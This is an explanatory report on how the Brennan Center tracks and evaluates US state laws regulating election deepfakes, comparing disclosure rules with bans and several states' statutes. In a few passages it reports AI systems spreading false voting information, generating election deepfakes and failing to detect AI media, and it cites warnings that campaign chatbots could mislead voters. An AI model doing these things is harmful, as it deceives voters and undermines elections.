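# Mekela Panditharatne and the Brennan Center's tracking of state laws on AI in elections

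## What does the Brennan Center track, and what did its 2024 count show?

The Brennan Center for Justice is a nonpartisan law and policy institute at New York University School of Law. It describes itself as part think tank and part advocacy group, and it works on voting rights, campaign finance, criminal justice and civil liberties. Since 2023 its staff have surveyed the laws US states have passed on deepfakes and other deceptive media in elections. The center's Elections and Government Program, led by its vice president, Lawrence Norden, does most of this work. Norden told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that much of the program's work is on election security and election technology, and that it took up AI partly because false claims about elections have led to threats against the officials who run them.

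Mekela Panditharatne is a lawyer in that program. The Brennan Center lists her as counsel, working on election reform, election security and voting. She has also guided projects on technology and democracy, according to her contributor page at Just Security, an online law journal. She previously worked in environmental law at the legal group Earthjustice, where she represented Native American tribes challenging an oil pipeline and the civil rights organisation NAACP in a suit over lead in drinking water. *An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI* (Panditharatne, Norden and colleagues, 2025), which lists her as first author, is the Center's fullest set of AI policy proposals and is addressed to both Congress and the states.

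### Labels, bans and the First Amendment

A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording that someone has generated or altered with AI so that it realistically shows something that did not happen. *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019*, an entry in Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, gives much the same definition. Some state laws regulate "synthetic media" and others "materially deceptive media", and two states can define the same phrase differently. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Elections* (Hooshidary and Kuckuk, 2024), a paper for the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), compared California and Michigan, which both use "materially deceptive media". California's definition doesn't mention technology, so it could cover a clip that someone doctored with ordinary editing software, while Michigan's covers only media that AI generated.

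State laws on deceptive AI-generated election content take two main forms. If a campaign releases a fabricated video in which its opponent promises to cut pensions, a disclosure law allows the video as long as a label says the footage is manipulated. A prohibition makes publishing the video unlawful even with a label, if it meets the statute's other conditions. A disclosure law can be worded as a prohibition. Arizona, for example, prohibits deceptive AI-generated content in the 90 days before an election unless the message includes a clear disclosure. Washington requires its label year-round. Colorado and Utah also require the file itself to contain information about who made the content, when, and with what program.

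The First Amendment is the main reason so few states have chosen outright bans. Courts protect speech about candidates and elections more closely than almost any other kind, and a law that forbids a message because of what it shows restricts speech based on its content. To defend such a law, a state ordinarily has to prove that it serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored, meaning it restricts no more speech than that interest requires. A statement does not lose protection just because it is false, and political satire has always put invented words into politicians' mouths. Requiring a label burdens speakers less because the video stays in circulation, but it still forces them to say something they would rather not.

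Kohls, who makes political parody videos, raised both objections in a suit over a California law. According to Tech Policy Press' *To Craft Effective State Laws on Deepfakes and Elections, Mind the Details*, Kohls argued that the law banned speech based on its content and compelled speech by requiring a disclaimer. California replied that the law aimed to prevent voter confusion, required a high standard of proof and applied only for a limited time. The early bans also had time limits. Minnesota's applied for 90 days before an election and Texas's for 30. In September 2024, Hooshidary and Kuckuk found that no state had completely banned deceptive AI political messages, and thought First Amendment concerns were the likely reason.

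### A tracker for Congress, surveys for the states

The Center does publish an "Artificial Intelligence Legislation Tracker", and it covers Congress. Ruppert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Tracker*, is the version of 9 November 2026. A bill from the 118th or 119th Congress (the sessions that began in 2023 and 2025) qualifies if at its core it does at least one of nine things:

- restricts the use of AI systems or clarifies how people may use them
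- requires evaluations of AI systems or their uses
- requires transparency, notice or labels
- sets up or names a regulator
- protects consumers through liability
- orders the government to study AI
- sets rules for the data underneath AI systems
- changes how the government buys AI
- directs the government to use AI, or to use more of it

Election deepfakes are therefore one of many subjects. The bills before the 118th Congress included a federal version of each state approach. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would have banned materially deceptive AI media about federal candidates, and the AI Transparency in Elections Act would have required a disclaimer on political advertisements.

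The tracker's name can mislead readers about its scope. Its own text, as copied by the AI reference site Longterm Wiki in March 2026, describes a repository of bills "introduced by Congress", but the site's entry *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* lists it as covering all US states. The Brennan Center's regular series on state legislation, *State Voting Laws Roundup* (2026), covers laws that make voting easier or harder. The Center does not appear to have a separate, regularly updated tracker of state AI election laws. It has published studies on that subject, each current only as of its date.

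In the earliest publication, *States Take the Lead on Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (6 November 2023), Norden reviewed state AI laws of every kind in the hope of giving Congress some ideas. Thirty states had passed more than 50 such laws in five years, many on consumer privacy, discrimination or the creation of expert commissions. Only California, Texas, Minnesota and Washington had laws against deceptive election media. Michigan, whose bill was still pending, joined them later that month. Norden compared the laws by features such as the media they cover and who may sue, and noted critics' view that defamation law might already deal with the worst abuses.

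A second state analysis, also under Norden's name, followed in July 2024 and supplied the count of bills. In the February 2025 report, Panditharatne and colleagues recommend what lawmakers should do in eight areas, from the government's own capacity to manage AI to the security of voting systems. On election deepfakes, which take up only part of the report, they favour disclosure rules, with prohibitions for a narrow class of especially harmful content. Judging by the bylines, Norden wrote the two early surveys, and Panditharatne's part in the Center's state work was the recommendations.

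### The count of 2024

NBC News reported that the Center counted 151 state bills on deepfakes or deceptive media from January to July 2024, about a quarter of all AI bills in the state legislatures. NBC also reported that 19 states had laws on political deepfakes. The Center's congressional tracker lists more than 150 bills from the 118th Congress, but those covered AI in general over two years, and none became law.

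In January 2024, robocalls in New Hampshire imitated President Joe Biden's voice to urge Democrats not to vote in the state's primary. Legislators in other states were already working on the issue. The 151 bills are a fair measure of their interest but a poor measure of how much law they made, because one proposal can account for several bills, as Public Citizen's *Tracker* shows in its bill-by-bill list. Idaho's legislators introduced a single proposal under three successive numbers before it passed in March 2024. Indiana's legislators considered four bills and enacted one. If the Center counted by bill number, these two states account for seven of the 151 bills but only two laws.

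Public Citizen, an advocacy group that campaigns for such laws, gives the month of each legislative step, so its list can also be used to count the states with laws on any date. On that list, 19 states had laws at the end of July 2024, the same number that NBC gave. Five of them had passed laws before 2024, so legislative activity that year had added 14 states by the end of July.

Other organisations also kept counts. RNA News' *15 states enact laws to regulate AI deepfakes in elections* (2024) reported an earlier total from Public Citizen. Axios did its own review for *Half of U.S. states seek to crack down on AI in elections* (2024), as did the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. NCSL raised its total by one a month after Hooshidary and Kuckuk wrote. StateScoop's *How state lawmakers, election officials are fighting AI deepfakes* (2024) reported a bill count by Voting Rights Lab,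 a nonpartisan group that analyses election legislation. Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) reviewed 2024 and included deepfake laws on every subject.

| Who counted | As of | What they counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting Rights Lab, in StateScoop | 2024 | Bills on AI election disinformation | Over 100, in 40 legislatures |
| Brennan Center, in NBC News | January to July 2024 | Bills on deepfakes or deceptive media | 151 |
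| Public Citizen, in RNA News | May 2024 | States with election deepfake laws | 15 |
| Ballotpedia | 10 July 2024 | Deepfake laws of all kinds passed that year | 52 |
| Public Citizen | End of July 2024 | States with election deepfake laws | 19 |
| Hooshidary and Kuckuk | September 2024 | States with laws on AI in political messaging | At least 18 |
| Axios | 22 September 2024 | States with election deepfake laws | 19 |
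| NCSL | October 2024 | States with laws on AI in elections | At least 19 |
| R Street Institute | 22 November 2024 | States with laws on deceptive AI election content | 20 |
| Ballotpedia | Start of 2025 | States with political deepfake laws | 21 |

The totals differ mostly because the groups counted different things. The Center and Voting Rights Lab counted bills, Ballotpedia counted 52 individual laws, and nearly everyone else counted states. Ballotpedia's total also looks large beside the others because election laws are a small part of deepfake legislation. Of the 64 deepfake laws that states adopted in roughly the first half of 2025, 42 dealt with sexually explicit material and eight with political communications.

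The counts of states differ mostly because they were made at different times. Public Citizen's list shows Arizona, Colorado, New Hampshire and Hawaii acting between the May total of 15 and the end of July. Delaware followed in October, which fits R Street's 20. Massachusetts came in November with a measure that expired the next February, and adding it gives Ballotpedia's 21. The sources don't always agree on dates, however. NCSL's paper says New Hampshire enacted its disclosure law in June 2024, while Public Citizen's list puts the same bill in August.

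The remaining differences between counts come from definitions, and no definition is obviously right. Counters can reasonably disagree about whether a statute that never mentions AI belongs on a list of AI laws. Some bills about AI and elections also have nothing to do with deepfakes. In 2023, for example, Arizona's legislature passed a bill to keep AI out of the machines that scan and tabulate ballots, but the governor vetoed it. Careful counts can be expected to differ by one or two states, and the 2024 counts agree rather well.

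### Who voted for these laws, and what they chose

Support came from both parties. Of the 20 states with such laws in the R Street Institute's count, Democrats controlled ten, Republicans controlled eight, and Arizona and Wisconsin each had a Republican legislature and a Democratic governor. In 13 of the 20, more than 90 per cent of lawmakers voted in favour. Democrats adopted the laws at a higher rate, since they controlled fewer states overall. The wide margins continued early in 2025 in the Kentucky House and the South Dakota Senate, but the little opposition there was came almost entirely from Republicans. The R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025) found that only one Democrat had voted against any of that year's proposals.

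Governors have been less reliable supporters of these bills. Jeff Landry of Louisiana, a Republican, vetoed two in June 2024 because he said they would restrict political speech, and Virginia's governor vetoed two more in March 2025. Louisiana still enacted a disclosure law in June 2026.

In November 2024 the R Street Institute put 18 of the 20 states in the disclosure group and only Texas and Minnesota in the prohibition group. Most states preferred disclosure rules, which were familiar because campaigns already had to label certain political advertisements, and which seemed more likely to survive a court challenge. R Street later moved California to the prohibition group, which made the split 17 to three. California had passed a law in September 2024 that shifted its approach from labelling towards prohibition, but a federal judge soon blocked it. The split therefore depends somewhat on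 how the laws are classified, even when the list of states does not change.

### The count in 2026

NCSL's total was 23 states in April 2025, when Underhill and Kuckuk (2025) presented it to Vermont legislators in *Deepfakes in Elections*. The legislators were considering a disclosure bill, which they enacted the following March. By June 2026 the total was 31. The Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026) reports that 28 of those states required disclosure and three (Maryland, Minnesota and Texas) prohibited certain deepfakes even with a label.

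Maryland's ban, the newest of the three, took effect on 1 June 2026. It is not limited to a period around an election, so it goes beyond anything NCSL had found two years earlier. But it covers only people who act knowingly or recklessly, with an aim such as influencing a voting decision. Prosecutors must also show that the deepfake harmed a current or potential voter or a ballot petition, or that its maker intended such harm.

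Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026), which also used NCSL's data, reported in August that 29 states had election deepfake laws in effect and that courts had permanently enjoined those of California and Hawaii. Both belonged to NCSL's disclosure group, which left 26 disclosure states and the three prohibition states. Other counts differ slightly. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*, from a firm that follows state legislation for clients, also counted 31 states in July but put Oregon among the prohibitions. A 2026 statement by Public Citizen implied 30 states. The group's bill-by-bill list, last updated on 21 October, contains enacted laws from 33 states, including Hawaii's enjoined law and Massachusetts' law, which has lapsed. A single number for 2026 is clear only if the writer specifies whether it covers all the laws that states have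 passed or just those they can enforce.

The list is still changing. California enacted another bill in September 2026. In Massachusetts, two bills passed the House and then failed in July, and the state took up a new one in October. Congress has legislated on deepfakes only when they are intimate images published without consent. Axios found no federal baseline for elections, though House Democrats planned to push for one in 2027 if they regained power. State laws do not always fill that gap. Louisiana's new rule for campaign advertisements excludes candidates for federal office, so a fabricated video of someone running for Congress there needs no AI label.

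## How does the Center sort state laws, and how do four states compare?

The Brennan Center's November 2023 survey sorts state laws on deceptive election media by six features: whether a law bans the content or requires a label, whether it names AI, what content it covers, who can bring a claim and against whom, whether liability is civil or criminal, and which time limits and exemptions apply. Norden explains California's law first and describes the others largely by how they differ from it. These features make the statutes easy to compare, though a few words in a definition can matter as much as a law's category.

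### What each feature decides

How much a label protects a campaign depends on whether the state bans manipulated media or requires disclosure. In California, a campaign that displays the words "This video has been manipulated" throughout its video, in readable type, has a complete defense to a claim. Texas and Minnesota have no such rule, but a label could still help a defendant there, because the Texas offence covers only videos made with intent to deceive and Minnesota's covers only recordings so realistic that a reasonable person would believe them. Neither statute settles how a court should treat a convincing fake with a prominent label.

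If a law covers only media that AI produced, a prosecutor or candidate has to prove that someone used AI to make the file, which may be hard when the clip is anonymous. Minnesota's broader definition avoids this problem by requiring only that the recording depended substantially on "technical means" and not on a person's skill at impersonation. It excludes a comedian's impression of the governor but includes a clip doctored with ordinary software. The Minnesota Secretary of State's public guide, *Minnesota Law Regulating Election-Related Deep Fakes 2024* (2024), describes deepfakes more narrowly than the statute does, as the product of AI tools.

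The type of content includes both the medium and the person shown. Texas's law covers only video, so it doesn't apply to a robocall in a candidate's cloned voice. California covers only false depictions of candidates, while Texas and Minnesota cover depictions of anyone if the purpose is to injure a candidate or influence the result. Norden points out that those two laws could therefore apply to deepfakes of election officials.

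California lets only the depicted candidate sue. That keeps political opponents from filing nuisance suits, but it leaves voters without a remedy if the candidate can't afford a lawsuit or would rather not draw attention to the fake. Norden notes that these state laws can be used against people other than the candidates, campaigns and committees that federal campaign finance law regulates, even if nobody spent any money. The survey doesn't discuss Texas's requirement that the same person both create the video and cause its publication, which means that someone who merely passes on another person's deepfake commits no offence there.

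Under a criminal law, a prosecutor decides whether to act, and a violator can go to jail. Under a civil law, the person suing has to do the work and pay the initial expenses, but can win a court order against the content, which may be what a candidate most wants before polling day. A state can use both. Norden classes Minnesota's law as criminal, but the statute also lets several parties ask a court for an injunction.

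Norden writes that the time limits, exemptions and harmful-purpose requirements appear to be an effort to overcome First Amendment challenges. A short election window restricts less speech, but it doesn't cover a fake that circulates earlier and that voters remember. The survey covers in less detail what a publisher must know about the recording, on which the four states differ sharply, and it doesn't treat believability as a separate feature. *Regulating Election Deepfakes* (Larkin, 2025) compared 18 state laws, 13 of which required that the media be believable to a reasonable person. Texas law instead considers whether the creator intended to deceive.

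### The four laws side by side

The comparison below follows the wording of the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 751* (2019), the Minnesota Legislature's *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence an Election* (2023) and the Michigan Legislature's *Act No. 265* (2023). For California, it uses the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 686* (2026), which reprints the law Norden surveyed and changes only its expiry date. The Texas penalty comes from Wangen's *Survey of deep fake and synthetic media legislation* (2024), a memorandum for Wyoming's legislature.

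| Feature | Texas (2019) | California (as surveyed in 2023) | Minnesota (2023) | Michigan (enacted November 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or disclosure | Ban | Disclosure | Ban | Disclosure |
| AI | Implied | Implied | Implied | Named |
| Media | Video | Image, audio, video | Image, audio, video | Image, audio, video |
| Person shown | Any real person | Candidates | Any individual | Any individual |
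| Who is liable | Someone who creates the video and causes its publication | Any distributor | Anyone who disseminates it or agrees to | Anyone who distributes it or agrees to |
| Knowledge of the fake | Intent to deceive when creating it | Actual malice | Knew, or reasonably should have known | Knew |
| Further purpose | To injure a candidate or influence the result | To injure the candidate's reputation or deceive a voter | To injure a candidate or influence the result | To harm a candidate and to change votes by deception |
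| Liability | Criminal: up to a year in jail and a $4,000 fine | Civil: court orders and damages | Criminal: usually up to 90 days and $1,000; court orders also available | Criminal: up to 90 days and $500 for a first violation; court orders also available |
| Who may seek a court order | Nobody named | The depicted candidate | State, county or city attorneys; the person shown; an injured candidate | The attorney general; the person shown; an injured candidate; groups representing deceived voters |
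| Election window | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days | 90 days |
| Exemptions | None | Labelled media; satire and parody; some news coverage and paid broadcasts | None | Labelled media |

Actual malice means knowing that the material is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. Minnesota's standard was much easier to meet, because carelessness alone could make a person guilty. In both Minnesota and Michigan, a repeat offence within five years can bring up to five years in prison.

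Michigan's law differs from the bill that Norden described, partly because legislators were still rewriting it. The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 5144* (2023), the version introduced on 12 October, covered both reckless and knowing distribution, and it applied to any fake that relied on "technical means". The Michigan Legislature's *Substitute for House Bill No. 5144* (2023), which the House passed five days before the survey came out, dropped recklessness and let groups representing voters go to court. Legislators added the reference to AI in the definition after that.

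The survey also appears to be wrong about Michigan. Norden wrote that the deepfake bill included California's exemption for satire and parody, but none of these three versions has one. According to the Elias Law Group, the exemption belongs to Michigan's separate rule for political advertisements. That rule, in a companion act of the Michigan Legislature (2023), covers paid advertisements about candidates or ballot questions that contain an image, recording or video generated entirely or substantially by AI. A Michigan parodist who posts an unpaid deepfake would have to rely on a label, or argue that no reasonable viewer would believe it.

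Washington's 2023 law is an early example of the disclosure model. It covers synthetic media depicting candidates and imposes only civil liability. According to Larkin, the law requires a statement that the media has been manipulated, sets rules for how the statement looks or sounds, and includes injunctions among its remedies. Its definition of synthetic media mentions "generative adversarial network techniques", a method in which one neural network makes fakes while another tries to detect them. The definition also includes "other digital technology", so new methods would not make the law obsolete.

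### Two cases at the end of 2023

Suppose a private person uses AI to make a convincing audio clip in which a candidate seems to admit taking bribes. The person posts it without a label 45 days before an election, hoping the candidate will lose.

Texas law doesn't apply, because the clip is audio and because 45 days is outside the 30-day window. Minnesota law applies because the clip falls within its 90-day window, the candidate did not consent, and the person who posted it knew it was fake and meant to hurt the candidate. A first offence could bring up to 90 days in jail, a fine of up to $1,000, or both. The candidate or the attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction.

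In California the candidate could sue for damages and an order against distribution, and the court would have to give the case priority. The candidate would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil claims require. The law's definition may also have a gap. It describes an "intentionally manipulated" recording of a candidate and compares the impression the recording gives with that of "the unaltered, original version". If software generated the whole clip, the defendant could argue that there was no original. Norden sensibly said only that "some AI-based deceptive content" would violate California's law.

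Michigan's governor signed its law on 30 November 2023, but it did not take effect until 13 February 2024, so it could not apply to a clip posted at the end of 2023. It would apply to a clip posted after it took effect if a prosecutor could prove that the clip was likely both to harm the candidate and to change votes by deceiving people. An injunction would be less useful than in California because the Michigan Legislature allowed only permanent injunctions, with no temporary order while the case is pending, and 45 days leaves little time to finish a lawsuit.

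If the clip were properly labeled, it would be lawful in California and Michigan, but in Minnesota the person who posted it would have to argue that the label kept the clip from being believable. If a supporter of the opposing candidate honestly but carelessly believed the clip was real and shared it, only Minnesota's 2023 law could make sharing it a crime.

The other case involves a fake video, posted 20 days before an election, that shows a real election official turning voters away from a polling place. Its maker wants to keep one candidate's supporters at home.

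The Texas and Minnesota bans both cover this video. The Texas definition requires a "real person" performing an action that did not occur, and the official is a real person even if they are not a candidate. The maker also published the video within 30 days of the election to influence the result. Minnesota's law applies for similar reasons and lets the official seek an injunction. The Texas section has no equivalent, so the official would depend on a prosecutor.

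California's 2019 law doesn't cover the video, because the official is not a candidate. It could cover a video of an official running for re-election, such as a county clerk, but the clerk would have to show that the maker intended to damage the clerk's reputation or affect votes for the clerk. The law might not cover a video meant to hurt someone else on the ballot.

Michigan's law was not yet in force for this case either. Once in force, it could apply, since it protects any "depicted individual" and the maker wanted to harm a candidate's chances, but the state must prove both that purpose and an intent to change voting behaviour. Michigan's law would not apply if the maker wanted to keep people at home so that a school tax would fail, because no candidate would be the target. The Texas and Minnesota laws still could, because an intent to influence the result is enough.

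### How the laws have changed since

The Texas Legislature's *Election Code* still has the 2019 wording. Norden mentioned a 2023 bill to cover altered images, which would also have lengthened the window for video to 90 days. A 2025 bill would have added audio, images and text but kept the 30-day window. Neither proposal is in the current code, and neither would have applied to the audio clip, because the 2023 bill didn't cover audio and the 2025 bill covered it only in the last 30 days.

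Minnesota revised its law in 2024. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election*, a person must know that the item is a deepfake or act with reckless disregard, so carelessness alone is no longer a crime. The ban now applies in the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and, for a primary or general election, after absentee voting has started. The amendments also exempt broadcasters that federal law requires to air a candidate's deepfake, and they require a candidate for state or local office who is convicted to forfeit the nomination or the office.

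California has made the most changes, mainly by adding laws. Legislators moved the expiry date of its 2019 statute from 2023 to 2027, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Elections* (2022) explains. In September 2026, they moved it again, to 2031. The table's California column is therefore still current, but it no longer describes all of the state's law.

On 17 September 2024 the governor signed three more bills, which the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) presented as building on the 2019 legislation. One of them, AB 2355, requires campaigns to disclose when their advertisements use AI-generated or substantially altered content, even without proof of malice.

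AB 2655 put duties on online services themselves. The 2019 law had left intact Section 230, the federal rule that generally protects these services from liability for what their users post. AB 2655 covers platforms with over a million California users, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act of 2024 (AB 2655)*. Skadden's *California Enacts New Laws To Combat AI-Generated Deceptive Election Content* (2024) describes a duty to use "state-of-the-art" procedures to identify and remove materially deceptive content, and to put disclaimers on some of it. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act of 2024* (2024), an earlier version also required a way for people to report such content.

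The third bill, AB 2839, changed almost every row of the table. AGORA's *California AB 2839 (Election Advertisements)* (2024) shows that it covers candidates, election officials, elected officials, and voting machines, ballots and polling places. The window opens 120 days before an election, and for election officials and equipment it closes 60 days after. Candidates, committees, election officials and anyone who sees or hears the content can sue. The definition includes media that someone "digitally created", which closes the possible gap for a clip with no original. A plaintiff no longer has to prove intent to injure, but the distributor must still know that the content is false or recklessly disregard the truth.

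AB 2839 also gave labels much less effect. Candidates could publish labelled deepfakes of themselves, and satirists could publish labelled parodies, but a label did not excuse a deceptive attack on an opponent. Before a federal judge blocked the law, it would have covered the polling-place video if the video was likely to falsely undermine confidence in the election's outcome.

In September 2026 California rewrote AB 2839's provisions through AB 502, in time for that November's election. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Elections* (2025) had described an earlier version of the bill as narrowing the law's scope. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 502* (2026), cuts the window to 30 days before an election, with 38 days afterwards for election officials and equipment. The person depicted in the content can sue, but people who only see it no longer can. Satire needs no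 label if a reasonable person would recognise it as satire. A required video label must be in standard Arial, with type at least 4 per cent of the display's height or width, whichever is less.

AB 502 applies to content that would be material to voters' decisions or to public confidence in an election's "process or outcome". That wording fits the polling-place video better than AB 2839's did, because a voter could believe the final count and still think officials had turned people away. The audio clip, at 45 days, is outside AB 502's window, but the candidate could still sue under the older law, which has a 60-day window, unless the person who posted the clip had labelled it.

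## Which state approaches does the Center favour, and which does it think fall short?

The Brennan Center prefers disclosure laws to bans, largely because of how courts treat political speech. Panditharatne and colleagues explain that the Supreme Court often finds that even vital government interests can't justify restrictions on political advertising. The Court has also recognised a compelling interest in an informed electorate. In *Citizens United* (2010), its decision on corporate spending in elections, it wrote that disclosure rules do not "prevent anyone from speaking", and courts have upheld many campaign finance rules on that reasoning.

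Panditharatne and colleagues apply the same reasoning to labels on deepfakes. Their case also depends on voters noticing and understanding the labels. Kuckuk (2025) told Vermont's legislators that research has not clearly shown that labels work.

### The conditions for a good disclosure law

The Center would require labels only for substantial manipulation. An image, video or recording would need one if it would leave a reasonable person with a significantly different understanding of what someone said or did. Panditharatne and colleagues accept that this test leaves out some harmful content, but they argue that disclaimers would become meaningless if almost every advertisement carried one.

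*Don't California My Arizona*, by Wilson and Woynerowski, describes AI-generated videos from the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral race that showed the candidate Spencer Pratt as Batman and Mayor Karen Bass as a version of the Joker. Nobody would mistake the videos for real events, so the Center's test would probably not require a label. Some states go further. Hayden Goldberg's Tech Policy Press comparison of state laws puts Oregon at the broad end, because its law applies to any campaign communication that contains synthetic media.

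Panditharatne and colleagues want the same rules for all digitally manipulated content that is likely to deceive reasonable people, however it was made, because even basic photo and video editing can produce a convincing fake. They also want the rules to cover audio, which is among the easiest kinds of content to fake convincingly. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, once left audio out of its disclosure rules.

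The label should be short and plain. The report's example, from New York's election law, reads "This (image, video, or audio) has been manipulated". Goldberg objects that voters learn from such labels that someone altered an advertisement, but not whether its content is false. He has proposed that labels identify the part that AI generated, which would give voters more information but would be hard to fit into a short disclaimer.

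The Center thinks the duty to label should fall mainly on people who pay to influence voters: candidates, parties, political action committees (PACs, which raise and spend money on elections), the people they hire, and others who buy advertising plainly aimed at voters. Campaign finance law already treats these speakers differently from everyone else. Panditharatne and colleagues expect more legal challenges to rules that cover ordinary people talking about politics.

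The drawback of this limit is that, under the Center's main rule, a private person who posts a fake recording of a candidate admitting to bribery would not have to label it unless they were paid. California's 2019 law applies to that person. Daniel Weiner, one of the report's five authors, is quoted in Good Morning America's *States are cracking down on deepfakes ahead of the 2024 election* as saying that ordinary people without many resources can now make reasonably convincing deepfakes more easily.

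The Center favours regulating large online platforms to fill part of this gap. Platforms would keep public databases of the political advertisements they sell and record which ones were generated or substantially altered by synthetic means. Lawmakers could also require them to use state-of-the-art tools to find and label deceptive election content, and to let affected people report it. The Center emphasises labelling, whereas California's AB 2655 also required platforms to remove some content.

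Panditharatne and colleagues also want AI-generated files to carry watermarks, signals that software can read even when people can't see them. They cite the California AI Transparency Act as the first US law to require watermarks for images, audio and video, and would strengthen it by making later users keep the watermark. Part of the act took effect on 3 August 2026, according to Axios.

A watermark helps voters only if the software they use checks for it. Ahmed (2026) reported for the Center in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* that most chatbots don't look for the digital labels the act requires. In the Center's tests, most chatbots could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) also describes these tests.

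Panditharatne and colleagues also think a disclosure law should have suitable exceptions. Most existing deepfake laws exempt some news coverage, and some exempt radio and television broadcasts, which federal rules already cover. They are more tentative about satire, but say there could be a case for exempting some of it because it is less likely to deceive people. They think a well-drafted exemption might have been appropriate for the video in a California case that imitated Kamala Harris disparaging her own candidacy.

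The report names Arizona, California, Michigan and Washington as pioneers in requiring disclaimers, but some of their laws don't meet its other conditions. Arizona's and Michigan's laws cover only media made with AI, and California's 2019 law isn't limited to paid speakers.

### Bans on deepfakes that keep people from voting

Panditharatne and colleagues don't think labels can solve the whole problem. Some viewers will miss a disclaimer, and people can edit it out before sharing the file. Officials also struggle to police advertisements that campaigns show only to small, selected audiences. The report therefore recommends targeted bans on especially harmful content with little or no value, above all lies about where, when or how to vote.

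Several states already have "deceptive practices" laws against such lies, whatever technology people use to spread them. The report cites Kansas, Minnesota and Virginia. Virginia's law covers false information about matters such as the date, time and place of an election or a voter's registration status. A fake video of a fire at a polling place could keep voters at home without misstating any of those facts.

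The Center's proposed ban is meant to cover that kind of video. It would apply in the 60 days before an election to anyone who knowingly distributes a digitally created or altered image, recording or video in order to prevent or deter people from voting. The material would also have to contain a false depiction of at least one of the following:

- damage to, defects in or obstacles to using voting machines, ballots, drop boxes or other equipment
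- an emergency at a polling place, or something else that keeps voters out
- an election worker stopping or hindering a voter

The fake video of an official turning voters away from a polling place fits this ban closely. Affected voters and groups that help them could sue, and state and federal authorities could also enforce the law. If election officials did not adequately correct the falsehood, attorneys general would have to. That duty could matter more than a penalty, because a correction can reach voters before polling day, which is usually too soon for a trial.

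The Center's proposed ban covers only knowing distribution, while the actual malice standard in California's 2019 law also covers reckless disregard of the truth. Someone who forwarded the video without caring whether it was real would not violate the Center's ban.

Panditharatne and colleagues also ask lawmakers to consider a narrowly tailored ban on content intended to cast false doubt on the legitimacy of an election, such as a fabricated video of officials miscounting votes. This would be harder to defend than a ban on lies about polling hours, because claims about whether an election was fair are a central part of political argument. Lies about polling hours can be checked, and they directly keep people from voting.

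The report also proposes extending deceptive practices laws to AI developers who design or distribute a tool in order to suppress votes. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the developer knew a particular statement was false, because a developer could train a chatbot on baseless claims about elections without ever seeing the specific false statement it gives a voter.

### Labels for campaign chatbots and bots

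A campaign can now use a chatbot to hold thousands of separate conversations with voters. Panditharatne and colleagues warn that a chatbot could give voters false information, promise things that are not in the candidate's platform, or use sensitive personal data to tailor its messages. Bayar (2026) repeated the warnings about false information and promises outside the platform in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, written for the Center after that year's midterm elections, as campaigns' use of chatbots grew.

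The Center would require campaigns, parties and PACs to label interactive chatbots, as well as social media accounts that use software to imitate people. An automated account that posts mostly AI-generated content would have to disclose both facts. The rule would also cover bots that only "like" posts or leave short comments, because these can exaggerate a candidate's popularity. Unlike the rule for deepfakes, it would apply whether or not a particular message is misleading. Voters would learn from the label that they are talking to a machine, but not whether the candidate will honour any promises in its replies.

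### Laws that are too broad or too narrow

Critics of overly broad deepfake laws cited Tennessee's ELVIS Act, signed in March 2024, as an example. The act amends a 1984 statute on the commercial use of people's names and likenesses, not an election law, and was mainly concerned with the imitation of singers. Latham & Watkins' *The ELVIS Act* explains that the act's definition of "voice" includes a simulation, and Skadden's *Tennessee Law Addresses Proliferation of Deepfakes* (2024) points out that liability extends to companies that provide the tools.

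Joseph Fishman, a law professor at Vanderbilt, was among those concerned that Tennessee's ELVIS Act could bar or chill legitimate speech, according to Adams and Reese's *ELVIS Act Tennessee Safeguards Against Deepfakes*. The act exempts satire, parody and commentary, but only as far as the First Amendment protects them. Wilson Sonsini's *The ELVIS Act* warns that this limit may make the exemption harder for defendants to rely on.

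The Center's approach to deepfakes depends on whether the content would deceive people, while the ELVIS Act depends on whether the person imitated gave permission. An imitation that fools nobody could therefore still be unlawful under the Act. The Center is not especially cautious about regulating toolmakers, however. Elsewhere in the report, Panditharatne and colleagues propose requiring AI developers to take reasonable care to prevent certain foreseeable harms to voters, which would cover far more companies than those that set out to suppress votes.

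In 2024 the Center mainly complained that state laws were too narrow. Tisler and Clapman (2024), in *Chatbots spread false information*, summarised a new Brennan Center analysis as showing that legislatures had focused almost only on deepfakes in political communications. They wanted future bills to put voters' interests first. Their main example was Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which told users it was too late to put Harris on the ballot in several states. X took more than a week to correct the error. No campaign ran the chatbot and its answers were text, so a law on deepfakes in campaign advertisements would not have applied.

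A law can also be too narrow in its details. The Center's 2025 proposals deal with some of these limits better than others:

- **Short election windows.** The Center's voter suppression ban would apply for 60 days, twice as long as Texas's ban, and the report doesn't propose any window for disclosure rules. Goldberg also favours 60 days, which leaves time to go to court. Longer windows can overlap: Goldberg calculated that California's AB 2839 could apply for nearly a whole year when a state holds several elections.
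- **Claims only for candidates.** Indiana lets only the affected candidate bring a complaint, while New Mexico also allows complaints from prosecutors, the person depicted and groups representing voters. The Center's voter suppression ban is closer to New Mexico's approach. Goldberg would make sure that local prosecutors can bring cases, since they know local campaigns.
- **Proof of actual malice.** The Center doesn't relax this requirement for individuals who spread suppression deepfakes. Its proposed standard is stricter.

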